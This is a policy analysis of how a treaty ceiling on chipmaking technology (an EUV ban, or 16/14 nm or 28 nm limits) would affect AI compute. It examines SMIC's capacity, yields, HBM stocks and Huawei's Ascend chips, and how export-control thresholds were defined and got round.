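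Huawei says these machines are in use. Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026) reports that the Atlas 950 has entered large-scale commercial use and that Huawei has brought forward the first Ascend 960 chips to early 2027. The company has also deployed more than 1,000 systems built on the 910C, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the full 384 chips, they total roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Overseas customers have been able to rent Ascend 950 clusters since 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

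### What it costs to split a model across more chips

Adding up the operations per second of many weak chips overstates what they can do together. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explained why on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026, when asked why AI companies couldn't simply use old 7 nm fabs. Large models run on many chips at once. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used 160 to serve one model. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, around one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and a tenth of that between racks. The smaller the share of the model that fits on each chip, the more data has to move over the slower links between chips.

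Patel gives the example of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which runs some models about 20 times as fast as the older Hopper generation (which includes the H100), although its arithmetic is only two or three times as fast. He notes that Nvidia makes both on the same process node, so the example shows how much good networking can improve performance. A designer held to an older node could achieve some of the same networking gains, but Patel thinks other improvements would be impossible on a 7 nm chip.

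The problem would be far worse at 28 nm than at 7 nm. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 190,000 dies of the same size at 7 nm, or 1.25 million at 28 nm. The figure of 35,000 wafers is therefore probably too low for training one very large model. It is more reliable for work that divides easily, such as running many copies of a small model.

Better packaging can recover some of the loss by putting several dies so close together that they behave almost like one chip, as Huawei did with two dies in the Ascend 910C. Patel objects that a competitor can probably use the same packaging techniques at 3 nm that a designer uses at 7 nm. The objection matters if the limit applies to only one country. Under a worldwide ceiling, nobody would have 3 nm chips, and the packaging gains would add to the total.

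### Can stacked 14 nm chips rival newer ones?

Some people in the Chinese chip industry go further and claim that combining older parts in a new way could nearly close the gap. TrendForce's *China Claims New Architecture Using 14nm Logic and 18nm DRAM* (2025) reports that Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, argued in 2025 that 14 nm logic joined to 18 nm DRAM (ordinary working memory) could approach Nvidia's 4 nm chips. The manufacturer would stack the memory directly on the processor by hybrid bonding, which joins the metal contacts of two dies without solder. Data would then travel a very short distance through many connections.

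Wei described only a design. Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs* calls it strictly hypothetical and found no evidence that anyone could build it with the technology available in China. Wei gave figures of 120 TFLOPS and 60 watts, or 2 TFLOPS per watt, but did not state the numerical precision. That efficiency would beat the H100's 1.4 if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, but would be about a quarter of the B200's 8.3 if it is for 4-bit. Geopolitechs reports that he also proposed a supercomputer capable of 10^21 operations a second. It would need more than 8 million chips at 120 TFLOPS each, and those chips would draw 500 MW.

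Since then a Chinese company, DFSX, has shown an actual chip of this kind. Mujtaba (2026), in *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech*, describes the DF1000, a 14 nm processor with DRAM bonded on top, which DFSX says it made entirely with Chinese suppliers. The company claims 520 TFLOPS at 16-bit precision, just over half the H100's rate, and memory bandwidth of 6.4 terabytes a second, nearly twice the H100's. The article reports no power consumption, yield or independent test results.

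The claimed speed is high but possible. An H100 redrawn at 14 nm would reach about 210 TFLOPS, while Galileo, the specialised 12 nm design in *Defying Moore*, reached 590 in simulation. DFSX may have a similarly specialised design, or the figure may be for several dies counted as one chip. Nobody can calculate how much computing power a wafer of these chips provides without knowing the area of silicon in each package.

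Stacking DRAM on a processor reduces the time the processor spends waiting for data, but it does not make the 14 nm circuits underneath calculate faster. The benefit should therefore be largest when a model generates text and smallest in training.

Huawei is also stacking layers of logic circuits. Caixin Global (2026) reports that a new Huawei phone processor reaches 238 million transistors per square millimetre this way, equal to Intel's 18A, and that the company hopes to match 1.4 nm chips by 2031. TSMC plans to mass-produce 1.4 nm chips by 2028. If Huawei bonds separately made layers together, the density of the finished chip overstates the gain, because each layer still uses its own area of wafer.

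### Packaging and memory

Epoch AI infers that packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), rather than logic wafers, were the main bottlenecks in AI chip production in 2025. The four chip designers it tracked took about 12 percent of the most advanced logic wafers, but over 90 percent of the world's HBM by value. They also took over 90 percent of the capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's packaging method that mounts processors and memory side by side on a shared base.

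An EUV ban would have cut the compute per wafer by about half. Wafers were the one major input that AI companies were not short of, so the companies could in principle have made up the loss by buying twice as many, though they would have had to outbid phone makers for them.

A logic ceiling would not affect most of an HBM stack, which consists mainly of DRAM dies that store the data. Memory companies make these dies with separate processes and use their own names for each generation, so a 28 nm ceiling on logic would not set a limit for DRAM fabs. The exception is the base die, the chip at the bottom of the stack that connects it to the processor. For the base die of HBM4, the generation that Nvidia's Rubin uses, SK Hynix relies on a 12 nm-class logic process at TSMC and Samsung on its own 4 nm process. A 28 nm ceiling would forbid both, but a state could fall back on older HBM, whose base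 dies do not need advanced logic. One gigawatt of Rubin systems takes about 61,000 logic wafers and 170,000 DRAM wafers, according to Patel's figures in Wallstreetcn's *The hottest chip research institution! SemiAnalysis founder* (2026). A treaty that also limited HBM would cover more of the production chain than one that limited only logic.

A ceiling would make packaging scarcer, because the same computing power would need many more dies. If processors take up half the area of a CoWoS package and memory the other half, and the amount of memory stays the same, rebuilding 2025's AI chips at 7 nm would take about 1.3 times the world's CoWoS supply for that year. At 16/14 nm it would take 2.6 times that supply, and at 28 nm about 6 times.

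This shortage would be temporary unless a treaty covered packaging too. TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, by the estimates Epoch AI uses. At that pace, it would grow sixfold in about three years. Designers could also put some of the chips in cheaper packages with ordinary memory, though data transfer would be slower.

Patel said in March 2026 that fabs were again becoming the main constraint, and that ASML's output of EUV scanners, now about 70 a year, would be the main constraint by 2028 or 2029. If he is right, a limit on logic chips would hurt AI companies more in 2029 than it would have in 2025. He also thought the shortage could push them back to 7 nm fabs even without a treaty, if they became desperate enough for computing power.

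### Does cheap electricity offset inefficient chips?

Patel and colleagues argue that China lacks silicon rather than power. They say that since 2011 it has added generating capacity equal to that of the entire United States grid, so it can run chips that waste electricity.

The arithmetic mostly supports them. Patel puts the full cost of running an H100 at $1.40 an hour, spread over five years. Electricity for the chip accounts for 7 cents of that, at an assumed price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same work would take 21 cents of electricity on 14 nm chips and 28 to 42 cents on 28 nm chips. Even at 42 cents, the hourly cost would rise by only 25 percent, and the increase would be smaller in a country with cheaper power.

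But the price of electricity doesn't include the equipment needed to use it. To match one gigawatt of Rubin systems, a state would need about 1.1 million wafers at 28 nm and roughly 5 to 10 gigawatts of power. It would have to build power stations, transformers, cooling plants and buildings for that load, as well as racks and networks for many times more chips. Patel estimates that a one-gigawatt Rubin data centre already costs around $50 billion.

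Cheap power is therefore most useful under an EUV ban, where the extra demand for power is modest. It does not help a state that cannot get enough working dies. At 28 nm, a state might have plenty of silicon but find it harder to supply enough power.

### How many months of delay?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model of a given quality had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If that continued, better algorithms would eventually cancel out the loss from a ceiling:

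delay = halving time × log₂(1 / share of compute left)

At 28 nm a wafer keeps 8 percent of its compute, a 12.5-fold reduction. Making up that loss takes 3.6 halvings, or 29 months at eight months per halving. The ranges below combine the most and least favourable values of both estimates.

| Limit | Compute left per wafer | Delay | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV ban (7 nm) | 53% | 7 months | 3–20 months |
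| 16/14 nm ceiling | 21% | 18 months | 10–51 months |
| 28 nm ceiling | 8% | 29 months | 14–71 months |

These delays are relative to a world that stays at 5 nm and makes the same number of wafers. Without a treaty, chipmakers would move to 3 nm and beyond. Measuring against 3 nm adds about five months to each central figure, and the advantage of unrestricted chips would keep growing with every new node.

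Two other effects would shorten the delay. Existing chips would keep running, so the total supply of computing would fall much less than the computing power from each new wafer. States could also make more wafers. Doubling production would cut eight months from the central estimate of the delay, which would more than cancel the effect of an EUV ban.

The largest uncertainty is whether algorithms would keep improving at the same pace. Researchers find and test new methods by running experiments, often on large numbers of chips. If computing power limits their work, a ceiling would also slow algorithmic progress, and the delays would be longer than those in the table. If they are limited mainly by ideas, a shortage of chips might push them to look harder for methods that need less computing power.

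## How many advanced chips can SMIC make without EUV?

In early 2026 SMIC could probably process between 20,000 and 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm or slightly better. Each wafer provided perhaps a sixth to a third as much computing power as one from TSMC's 5 nm lines. SMIC is the best available test of an EUV ban, because China has never received an EUV scanner. But SMIC also lacks other things that an EUV ban would not restrict, including some American etching and measuring machines, and its customers are short of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). These shortages explain much of the gap in finished AI chips.

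### From the first 7 nm chips to N+3

The first Trump administration persuaded the Dutch government in 2019 to block exports of EUV scanners to China, according to McGuire (2025), a former American official, in *Protecting the Foundation*, testimony to Congress. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* says that ASML was about to ship the machines to China in early 2020. That March 2025 report, from a Washington think tank, relies heavily on unnamed industry sources.

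SMIC used immersion DUV instead of EUV. CSIS dates the start of 7 nm production at SMIC's SN2 plant in Shanghai to July 2021. The research firm SemiAnalysis identified chips from the first version of the process, N+1, in 2022. The second version, N+2, appeared in 2023 in the Kirin 9000S, the processor of a new Huawei phone. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) judged N+2 a true 7 nm process by density. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* reports that N+2 is said to be a close copy of TSMC's process.

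In the same article, Patel, Ahmad and Xie predicted that SMIC's next process, N+3, would be a real 5 nm process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, and that Huawei would have a chip on it in 2025 or 2026. Huawei's Kirin 9030 arrived on time in late 2025, but the process fell short of the prediction. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, 2025), based on a laboratory teardown, describes N+3 as an extension of SMIC's 7 nm process that is significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner cut up the same chip for SemiAnalysis, which competes with TechInsights for teardown business, and reached the same conclusion.

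The table compares their measurements with the figures given earlier for TSMC's 5 nm process. The N+2 column is calculated from the percentage changes they report between SMIC's two processes, and its density figure assumes that the number of transistors scales with the area of a standard cell.

| | SMIC N+2 | SMIC N+3 | TSMC 6 nm | TSMC 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch | 63 nm | 57 nm | 57 nm | 51 nm |
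| Tightest metal pitch | 40 nm | 32.5 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
| Height of a standard cell | 252 nm | 228 nm | 240 nm | 210 nm |
| Million transistors per mm² | about 93 | 113 | 108 | about 138 |

N+3 is therefore about 82 percent as dense as TSMC's 5 nm process and slightly denser than TSMC's 6 nm process, which uses some EUV. SMIC achieved this partly by using quadruple patterning for the fins and the lowest metal layer, whereas TSMC's 6 nm process needs only double patterning for its metal. The next two metal layers, at 38 and 40 nm, are about as fine as double patterning allows. SMIC also saves space by placing gate contacts directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC's 6 nm process does not do.

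Speed and power use matter as well as density. Ahmad and Wagner report that Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more integer work than the fastest core in the Kirin 9030, while using 1 watt instead of 4.5. Apple uses newer TSMC nodes, but part of that gap comes from Huawei's core design, so SMIC's process doesn't account for all of it.

They also think SMIC can go further without EUV. A hypothetical N+4 node could match the density of TSMC's 5 nm process if SMIC reduced the cell height to 198 nm and used quadruple patterning on more layers. They say each change is plausible alone, but the two together would make this step harder than the one from N+2 to N+3. TSMC's 5 nm chips were in phones in 2020, so SMIC is already more than five years behind in density.

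### How many of the dies work?

The American Enterprise Institute said in an April 2026 report that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40–50 percent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 percent. It cited a March 2025 news item from TechPowerUp, published before SMIC had finished the process, whose headline described the higher cost as a projection. The teardowns did not find this process in the Kirin 9030.

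The evidence on 7 nm yields is a little better, but SMIC doesn't publish them, so all of it comes from leaks and inference. CSIS's sources said in early 2025 that about 20 percent of Huawei's Ascend 910B dies came out fully functional. About 80 of these 666 mm² dies fit on a wafer, so each wafer gave about 16 good ones. The Financial Times had reported 40 percent in February 2025. CSIS's sources rejected that figure, and CSIS suggests the newspaper's sources may have included dies that work at reduced performance.

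Two less well-sourced figures fall around these. Patel, Ahmad and Xie heard in 2023 that N+2 had about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, twice the level of TSMC's 5 and 6 nm processes. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026), an item on a Russian trade site, reports a rumour of 30 percent yield at 7 nm.

The yield formula used earlier, e^(−A·D), makes the figures comparable. For the phone processors, the table uses an assumed die area of 140 mm², the size of the Kirin 9030.

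| Date | Source | What it describes | Yield | Defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Patel and colleagues | N+2 | 39% on an Ascend die (calculated) | 0.14 |
| February 2025 | Financial Times, via CSIS | AI dies | 40% | 0.14 |
| March 2025 | CSIS | Ascend 910B dies | 20% | 0.24 |
| March 2025 | CSIS | Phone processors | 50–70% | 0.25–0.5 |
| February 2026 | MForum.ru | 7 nm, rumour | 30% on an Ascend die (assumed) | 0.18 |

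The Financial Times figure is consistent with the hearsay from 2023. CSIS's 20 percent fits the top of its own range for phone processors but not the bottom, which would imply that fewer than one Ascend die in 20 works. A yield of 20 to 40 percent seems a fair estimate for 2025. Yields have probably risen since then as production grew, but no well-sourced newer figure has come out.

For comparison, CSIS says about 41.5 percent of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when the company moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. Those dies were larger, and larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, so TSMC's defect rate was about 0.11 per square centimeter. SMIC's rate may have been close to that or more than twice as high.

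N+3 is harder to judge because the teardowns covered a phone processor about a fifth the size of an Ascend die. TechInsights analyst Rajesh Krishnamurthy, quoted by 3DTested, expects N+3 to have significant yield problems.

### What does a wafer cost?

In 2023 Patel and colleagues estimated that making 5 nm chips without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55–60 percent. Lithography made up about 30 percent of the cost of a 5 nm wafer, so the wafer would cost only about 20 percent more. Their estimate left out the cost of lower yields. It and the later projection of 40–50 percent are the only figures available, and neither comes from SMIC's accounts.

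Yield matters far more than either. At 0.06 defects per square centimetre, the level assumed earlier for TSMC, 67 percent of Ascend-sized dies would work. If only 20 percent of SMIC's dies worked and its wafers cost 45 percent more, each working die would cost nearly five times as much as TSMC's. A commercial chipmaker would lose its customers at that price, but a government might accept it, since the silicon would still cost little compared with running the chip for several years.

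SMIC's customers don't seem to be paying such a premium. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, from August 2026, quotes SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, as saying that a big gap remains between SMIC's prices and the industry's leading ones. He wanted to raise prices to what he called a fairer level. SMIC made a net profit of $479 million that quarter, but most of its wafers are made on older nodes, so the profit is weak evidence of what 7 nm production costs.

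### How many wafers a month?

Estimates of SMIC's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (September 2025), Patel, Kourabi and colleagues gave what they called a conservative forecast of 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 80,000 in 2027. Five months later, Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) relayed a figure of less than 20,000 wafers for all of China. Reuters does not specify whether this is a monthly figure, but MForum.ru reports the same numbers as monthly.

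| Date | Source | Wafers a month | Forecast or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Patel and colleagues | Not given | 30,000 from the first 7 nm fab, some quarters after mid-2024 |
| March 2025 | CSIS | 20,000 | 50,000 by the end of 2025 |
| September 2025 | Patel and colleagues | Not given | 45,000 by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026, 80,000 in 2027 |
| February 2026 | Nikkei, via Reuters | Under 20,000 (all China) | 100,000 in one to two years |

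The estimates may differ partly because some measure capacity and others measure output, since a fab can have the machines for 45,000 wafers and still be learning to run them. The Nikkei figure may also use a narrower definition of an advanced chip. But SMIC presumably has little idle 7 nm capacity, because its customers would use it. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) described that capacity in July as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. Zhao said in August that SMIC could not fully meet demand, although he attributed the surge in demand mostly to power-management and other supporting chips. This evidence favours the lower half of the range for early 2026.

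7 nm chips are a small part of SMIC's output. The company shipped 2.9 million wafers in the second quarter of 2026, counted as 200 mm wafers, which equals about 430,000 of the larger 300 mm wafers a month. Advanced production of 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month would be 5 to 10 percent of that.

SMIC may soon not be the only Chinese company mass-producing advanced chips. In 2025, Patel and colleagues thought that fabs they believe Huawei owns could together overtake SMIC by 2026. That had apparently not happened by August 2026, when Tom's Hardware still called SMIC the only Chinese foundry mass-producing 7 nm-class chips. But Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, the country's second-largest foundry, at the government's direction. If Hua Hong starts making chips with them, a treaty inspector who watched only SMIC would miss part of China's advanced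 production.

### Does China have enough scanners?

The American Enterprise Institute estimates capacity from the number of machines China buys. ASML shipped 129 relevant immersion scanners in 2024, and Chinese buyers took about 70 percent of its immersion sales, or around 90 machines. McGuire gives the same number and says that China bought only 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. Most of the machines can expose 275 to 330 wafers an hour. Running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour, one machine makes 2.4 million passes a year. The institute concludes from this that a single year's purchases could support production of several million 7 nm wafers a year.

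No fab runs a scanner at its rated speed all year, because scanners stop for maintenance, wait for wafers and repeat bad exposures. Patel and colleagues also think ASML's rated speed assumes a low dose of light, and they use 165 wafers an hour for SMIC. They count about 60 layers for SMIC's 7 nm process, though only about 40 need the best scanners. WikiChip Fuse estimated that TSMC's first 7 nm process used about 87 masks, and the cautious case below assumes that each one needs an immersion exposure. The uptime figures are assumptions.

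| | American Enterprise Institute's ceiling | Central case | Cautious case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers exposed per hour | 275 | 165 | 165 |
| Uptime | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Passes per machine per year | 2.4 million | 1.16 million | 1.01 million |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 80 | 60 | 87 |
| Finished wafers a year from 90 machines | 2.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.0 million |
| Finished wafers a month | 226,000 | 145,000 | 87,000 |

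"Several million" is too high, because even the upper limit is under three million, but the institute's main point still holds. Under cautious assumptions, the scanners China bought in one year could print 87,000 wafers a month, about twice the higher estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity. Making 45,000 wafers a month would take 28 to 46 scanners, and making 20,000 would take 13 to 21.

Many of these scanners went to Chinese fabs making 28 nm and older chips, which also need them. Still, CSIS's sources said in December 2024 that SMIC had enough immersion scanners for 85,000 wafers a month at its two advanced plants, one of which concentrates on 14 nm. SMIC was then making about 20,000 wafers a month at 7 nm.

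According to CSIS, the bottleneck was American equipment for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement. SMIC eased it by buying machines from other Chinese companies, including SiEn and Pensun, which had assured their American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm. Some of the machines had never run. After SMIC completed the purchase in early 2025, its main limit was the size of the building.

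McGuire says that Dutch and Japanese firms still keep staff at advanced Chinese fabs, and that China probably could not keep its immersion scanners running without ASML's servicing. According to the American Enterprise Institute, the scanners get specialised servicing about every six months. SMIC's output therefore shows what a fab can make without EUV while ASML still maintains its other machines. A treaty member under a simple EUV ban would be in the same position.

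### Whose dies are in Huawei's chips?

Huawei's sales of Ascend AI chips are weak evidence of what SMIC can make, because TSMC made most of the dies. CSIS reports that Huawei obtained more than 2 million dies from TSMC, and Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million.

They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly the single-die 910B, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 of the two-die 910C. If every 2024 chip had one die, the two years' shipments contain about 2 million dies. CSIS's sources said that a quarter of 910Cs failed in packaging, so Huawei would have used about 2.4 million dies to make those shipments.

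That is less than 2.9 million, so on the higher estimate of the TSMC stock, Huawei could have shipped every Ascend of 2024 and 2025 without any working dies from SMIC. On CSIS's lower estimate, SMIC would have had to supply at most a few hundred thousand dies. SMIC did make Ascend dies in this period, but shipment figures alone aren't enough to work out how many.

Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out by the middle of 2026, so 2026 is the first year Ascend production tests SMIC's capacity. The American Enterprise Institute puts Huawei's target for the year at 1.6 million dies. At 16 good dies per wafer, SMIC would have to process 100,000 wafers, or about 8,300 a month. At a 40 percent yield, it would need half as many. Even by the lowest estimate of its capacity, SMIC could meet the target and still have more than half its advanced wafers left for phones and for other companies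 waiting for capacity.

### How much HBM does China have?

Patel and colleagues argue that HBM, rather than SMIC, limits Chinese output. They estimate that China obtained 13 million HBM stacks from abroad. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between when the United States announced controls in December 2024 and when it enforced them. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would be enough for 1.6 million chips.

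They expected that stock to run out by the end of 2025. After that, China would depend on CXMT, its main maker of DRAM, which they thought could produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They calculated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million with unlimited HBM. Beijing's behaviour gives their argument some support, since Chinese negotiators had asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but not those on lithography.

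CSIS's sources said, less precisely, in early 2025 that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a year of its planned production. This is consistent with a shortage in 2026 but doesn't imply one.

The stock may also have lasted longer than Patel and colleagues expected. If each die takes four stacks, the Ascend chips made in 2024 and 2025 used 8 to 10 million of the 13 million stacks, depending on how many Huawei lost in failed packages. The remaining 3 to 5 million would be enough for about 400,000 to 600,000 more 910Cs, or fewer if other Chinese companies had used some of the stacks. CXMT could also produce more than expected. Patel and colleagues write that it could make tens of millions of stacks with less than half of its wafers if it had the machines to convert its lines.

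Chinese production of AI chips doesn't seem to have collapsed in 2026. Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, more than doubled its revenue in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Hardware, and Huawei says its newer Ascend systems are in large-scale commercial use. This evidence is indirect, because revenue can rise through higher prices or sales of old stock, and Huawei's statements don't show how many chips were made. But if designers are competing for SMIC's wafers, as Liang and Li report, they presumably expect to find memory to go with them. HBM is probably still scarce in China, but the shortage seems to limit production less than the 2025 forecast implied.

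### What survives without EUV?

The earlier estimate that a 7 nm wafer provides 53 percent as much compute as a 5 nm wafer holds only if yields are equal, but SMIC's yields are lower than TSMC's. The next table adjusts for this, assuming that TSMC's 5 nm yield is 67 percent for an Ascend-sized die.

| Fab without EUV | Yield on a 666 mm² die | Compute per wafer against TSMC 5 nm |
|---|---|---|
| As good as TSMC's 5 nm lines | 67% | 53% |
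| TSMC's 7 nm defect rate in 2020 | 49% | 39% |
| SMIC, Financial Times yield | 40% | 32% |
| SMIC, CSIS yield | 20% | 16% |

An estimate based on Huawei's actual chips is nearly the same. A 910C performs about 0.79 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100, or 0.39 times for each of its two dies. A wafer with 16 to 32 good dies therefore matches the 16-bit performance of 6 to 13 H100s, or 18 to 35 percent of the 36 H100s from a 5 nm wafer.

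The lack of EUV explains the fall to between 39 and 53 percent. The lower figure probably overstates its effect, because TSMC's yields at 7 nm kept improving. The further fall to 16–32 percent reflects SMIC's own difficulties. CSIS blames a shortage of inspection and measuring machines, and adds that SMIC's engineers had less chance to learn because volumes were low. TSMC had neither problem when, according to Patel and colleagues, it used the same series of immersion scanners to process more than 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm.

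If SMIC used N+3 for AI chips, the node's higher density would raise the figure in the top row to about 65 percent at the same clock speed. But the extra quadruple patterning could easily reduce yield enough to outweigh the gain in density.

McGuire says China's best AI chip has 20 percent of the processing power of the best American one, and that company roadmaps imply a drop to 4 percent by the end of 2027. He takes this as evidence that export controls work. But the ratio compares whole products, which also differ in design, memory and number of dies, so it is a poor guide to how much China loses per wafer by lacking EUV.

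The total depends on which other inputs are in short supply. The table below gives four scenarios for China in 2026 and compares each with roughly 14 million H100-equivalents. That is the number in the 400,000 wafers that Epoch AI attributes to the four main AI chip designers in 2025. The last two rows assume that SMIC can make 60,000 advanced wafers a month and uses them all for AI. If the true number is nearer 20,000 a month, the figures in those rows fall by two-thirds.

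| What limits production | H100-equivalents in a year | Share of 2025's AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM, with no foreign stock left | 0.2 million | about 1.5% |
| Huawei's target of 1.6 million dies | 0.5–0.6 million | 3–4% |
| SMIC's wafers and yields, HBM plentiful | about 4 million | 27% |
| As above, with TSMC's 7 nm yields and an H100-class design | 10–14 million | 70–95% |

The first row is in line with the American Enterprise Institute's estimate that China has 1 to 2 percent of the capacity of the American-led chip industry. All four rows describe a country without EUV. The first and third rows differ entirely because of memory, while the third and fourth differ because of design and the quality of SMIC's production.

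A worldwide EUV ban would affect fabs much larger than SMIC's. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that a 7 nm wafer made without EUV takes one and a half to two times as many hours on immersion scanners as TSMC needs with EUV. If those scanners were the bottleneck, today's leading fabs could process only half to two-thirds as many wafers, and the total computing power of the chips they made would fall to 20–35 percent of what it would otherwise be. That share would recover towards 39–53 percent as the fabs bought more immersion scanners, which the ban would still allow. Computing power for AI could fall less than the total if AI companies outbid phone makers for wafers.

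## Where could the legal line be drawn, and at what civilian cost?

The most promising legal line is a minimum distance between neighbouring features on the finished wafer, backed by a list of forbidden machines. Node names would be a poor basis for a limit because companies choose them. The United States and its allies have tried several other measures in their export controls since 2022, and Chinese fabs have found ways around most of them. The effect on civilians depends heavily on where the line falls. An EUV ban would take new phones back to roughly the chip technology of 2018, and a 28 nm ceiling to that of 2013.

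### Why "no chips below 14 nm" would not work

According to WikiChip, the industry's technology roadmap traditionally defined a node as the smallest half-pitch of a chip's first layer of metal lines, but by 2006 it had replaced that definition with several separate indicators.

Suppose a treaty banned chips "below 14 nm" and measured them by half-pitch, the old definition of a node. TSMC's 5 nm process has a tightest metal pitch of 28 nm, so its half-pitch is exactly 14 nm and the treaty would allow it. The treaty would also allow Intel's 18A, which would count as an 18 nm process. If the treaty instead relied on the names companies give their processes, a chipmaker could avoid the ban by renaming its process. SMIC already calls its most advanced processes N+1, N+2 and N+3, names that don't include a length.

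| Measure | Where it could draw a line | How a fab could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Metal pitch | Between 28 nm and 16/14 nm, where single exposures stop working | Arrange cells more tightly at the same pitch |
| Gate pitch | Between 28 nm and 16/14 nm | Shrink the wiring and leave the gates alone |
| Transistor density | Anywhere, once the treaty fixes a test circuit | Add sparse circuits, or stack dies |
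| Transistor shape | Between flat transistors and fins | Keep shrinking flat transistors |
| Wavelength | Between DUV and EUV | Use multipatterning, or print without light |
| Scanner overlay | Between older and newer immersion scanners | Run the scanner more slowly and carefully |
| Patterning steps | Between single and repeated exposures | Multiply lines with spacers |

Transistor density is the measure closest to what the treaty is meant to limit, but it depends on the chip as well as the process. The H100 has 98 million transistors per square millimetre, while TSMC's 5 nm process can reach about 138 million. A limit of 100 million would allow the H100 if inspectors measured the chip's actual density, but forbid it if they measured the maximum density of the process.

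Transistor shape is easy to see under an electron microscope and hard to dispute, but it does not always match the other measures. Intel used fin-shaped transistors in chips it called 22 nm, while other companies sell 22 nm chips with flat ones, built on a thin film of silicon over an insulator.

### What the export controls caught and missed

Export controls are the best precedent for drafting a treaty limit, because officials had to define what counts as an advanced chip or machine. The chip thresholds below come from CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, and the scanner thresholds come from *Litho World & Commerce*, a 2023 article by Graphien, a pseudonymous industry veteran.

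| Date | Government | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Logic: fins or a more advanced transistor, meaning 16/14 nm and below |
| | | DRAM: 18 nm half-pitch or less |
| | | NAND (flash memory): 128 layers or more |
| | | Scanners: resolution of 45 nm or less, with k1 set at 0.35 |
| June 2023 | Netherlands | Scanners: resolution below 45 nm with k1 at 0.25, and overlay below 1.5 nm |
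| October 2023 | United States | As the Dutch rule, plus scanners with an overlay of 1.5 to 2.4 nm |

The American chip thresholds of 2022 were reasonable definitions. Officials used a different measure for each kind of chip, since flash memory improves mainly by adding layers. The weakness was in how they applied the thresholds to chipmaking machines. CSIS separates 11 types of equipment that only advanced fabs need from a much longer list that old and new fabs share. Chinese companies could no longer buy the first group from the United States. They needed a licence for the second group only if the receiving plant made advanced chips, so SMIC's 28 nm plants could keep buying machines that its 14 nm plants could not.

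That rule relied on what a buyer said it would make, and SMIC got round it by buying machines from companies that had promised to make only older chips.

Immersion scanners slipped through because of a single number. The American rule calculated resolution from the formula k1 × λ / NA, with k1 fixed at 0.35:

0.35 × 193 / 1.35 = 50 nm

Under the rule's definition, an immersion scanner therefore missed the 45 nm threshold, although Graphien says fabs can print down to 38 nm with one. No scanner that uses water could have met the threshold, because it would have needed a numerical aperture of 1.50. The aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of the liquid, about 1.44 for water at this wavelength.

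The Dutch corrected k1 to 0.25, which gives an immersion scanner a resolution of 36 nm. A dry scanner has air under the lens, which keeps its numerical aperture below 1 and its resolution above 48 nm, so the 45 nm threshold separates the two types. But the Dutch rule also had the overlay threshold, and ASML's 1980Di scanner fell outside it. Graphien reads the two thresholds as separate bans and says the authorities never enforced the one on resolution. The 1980Di would also have gone unrestricted if the rule covered only scanners that met both conditions, so a treaty would need to specify whether its conditions are joined by "and" or "or".

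Overlay turned out to be a poor threshold because it depends on how a fab works. The rules use the overlay measured on one scanner, but fabs usually pass wafers between several matched scanners, which nearly doubles the error. Officials seem to have assumed that SMIC would do the same. Graphien explains that a fab can instead send the few most difficult layers through the same scanner each time. It can also run the scanner more slowly, measure more alignment marks, and strip and reprint any layer that comes out badly. These methods cost money, since a fab that reprints 30 percent of its wafers needs 30 percent more scanners, but SMIC could afford them.

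In October 2023 the United States adopted the Dutch k1 value and widened the overlay range. The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), also added legal definitions of "extreme ultraviolet" and "advanced-node integrated circuits". Any American content was now enough to bring some foreign-made machines under American law. Graphien expected the rule to block 7 nm and 10 nm production but not 14 nm.

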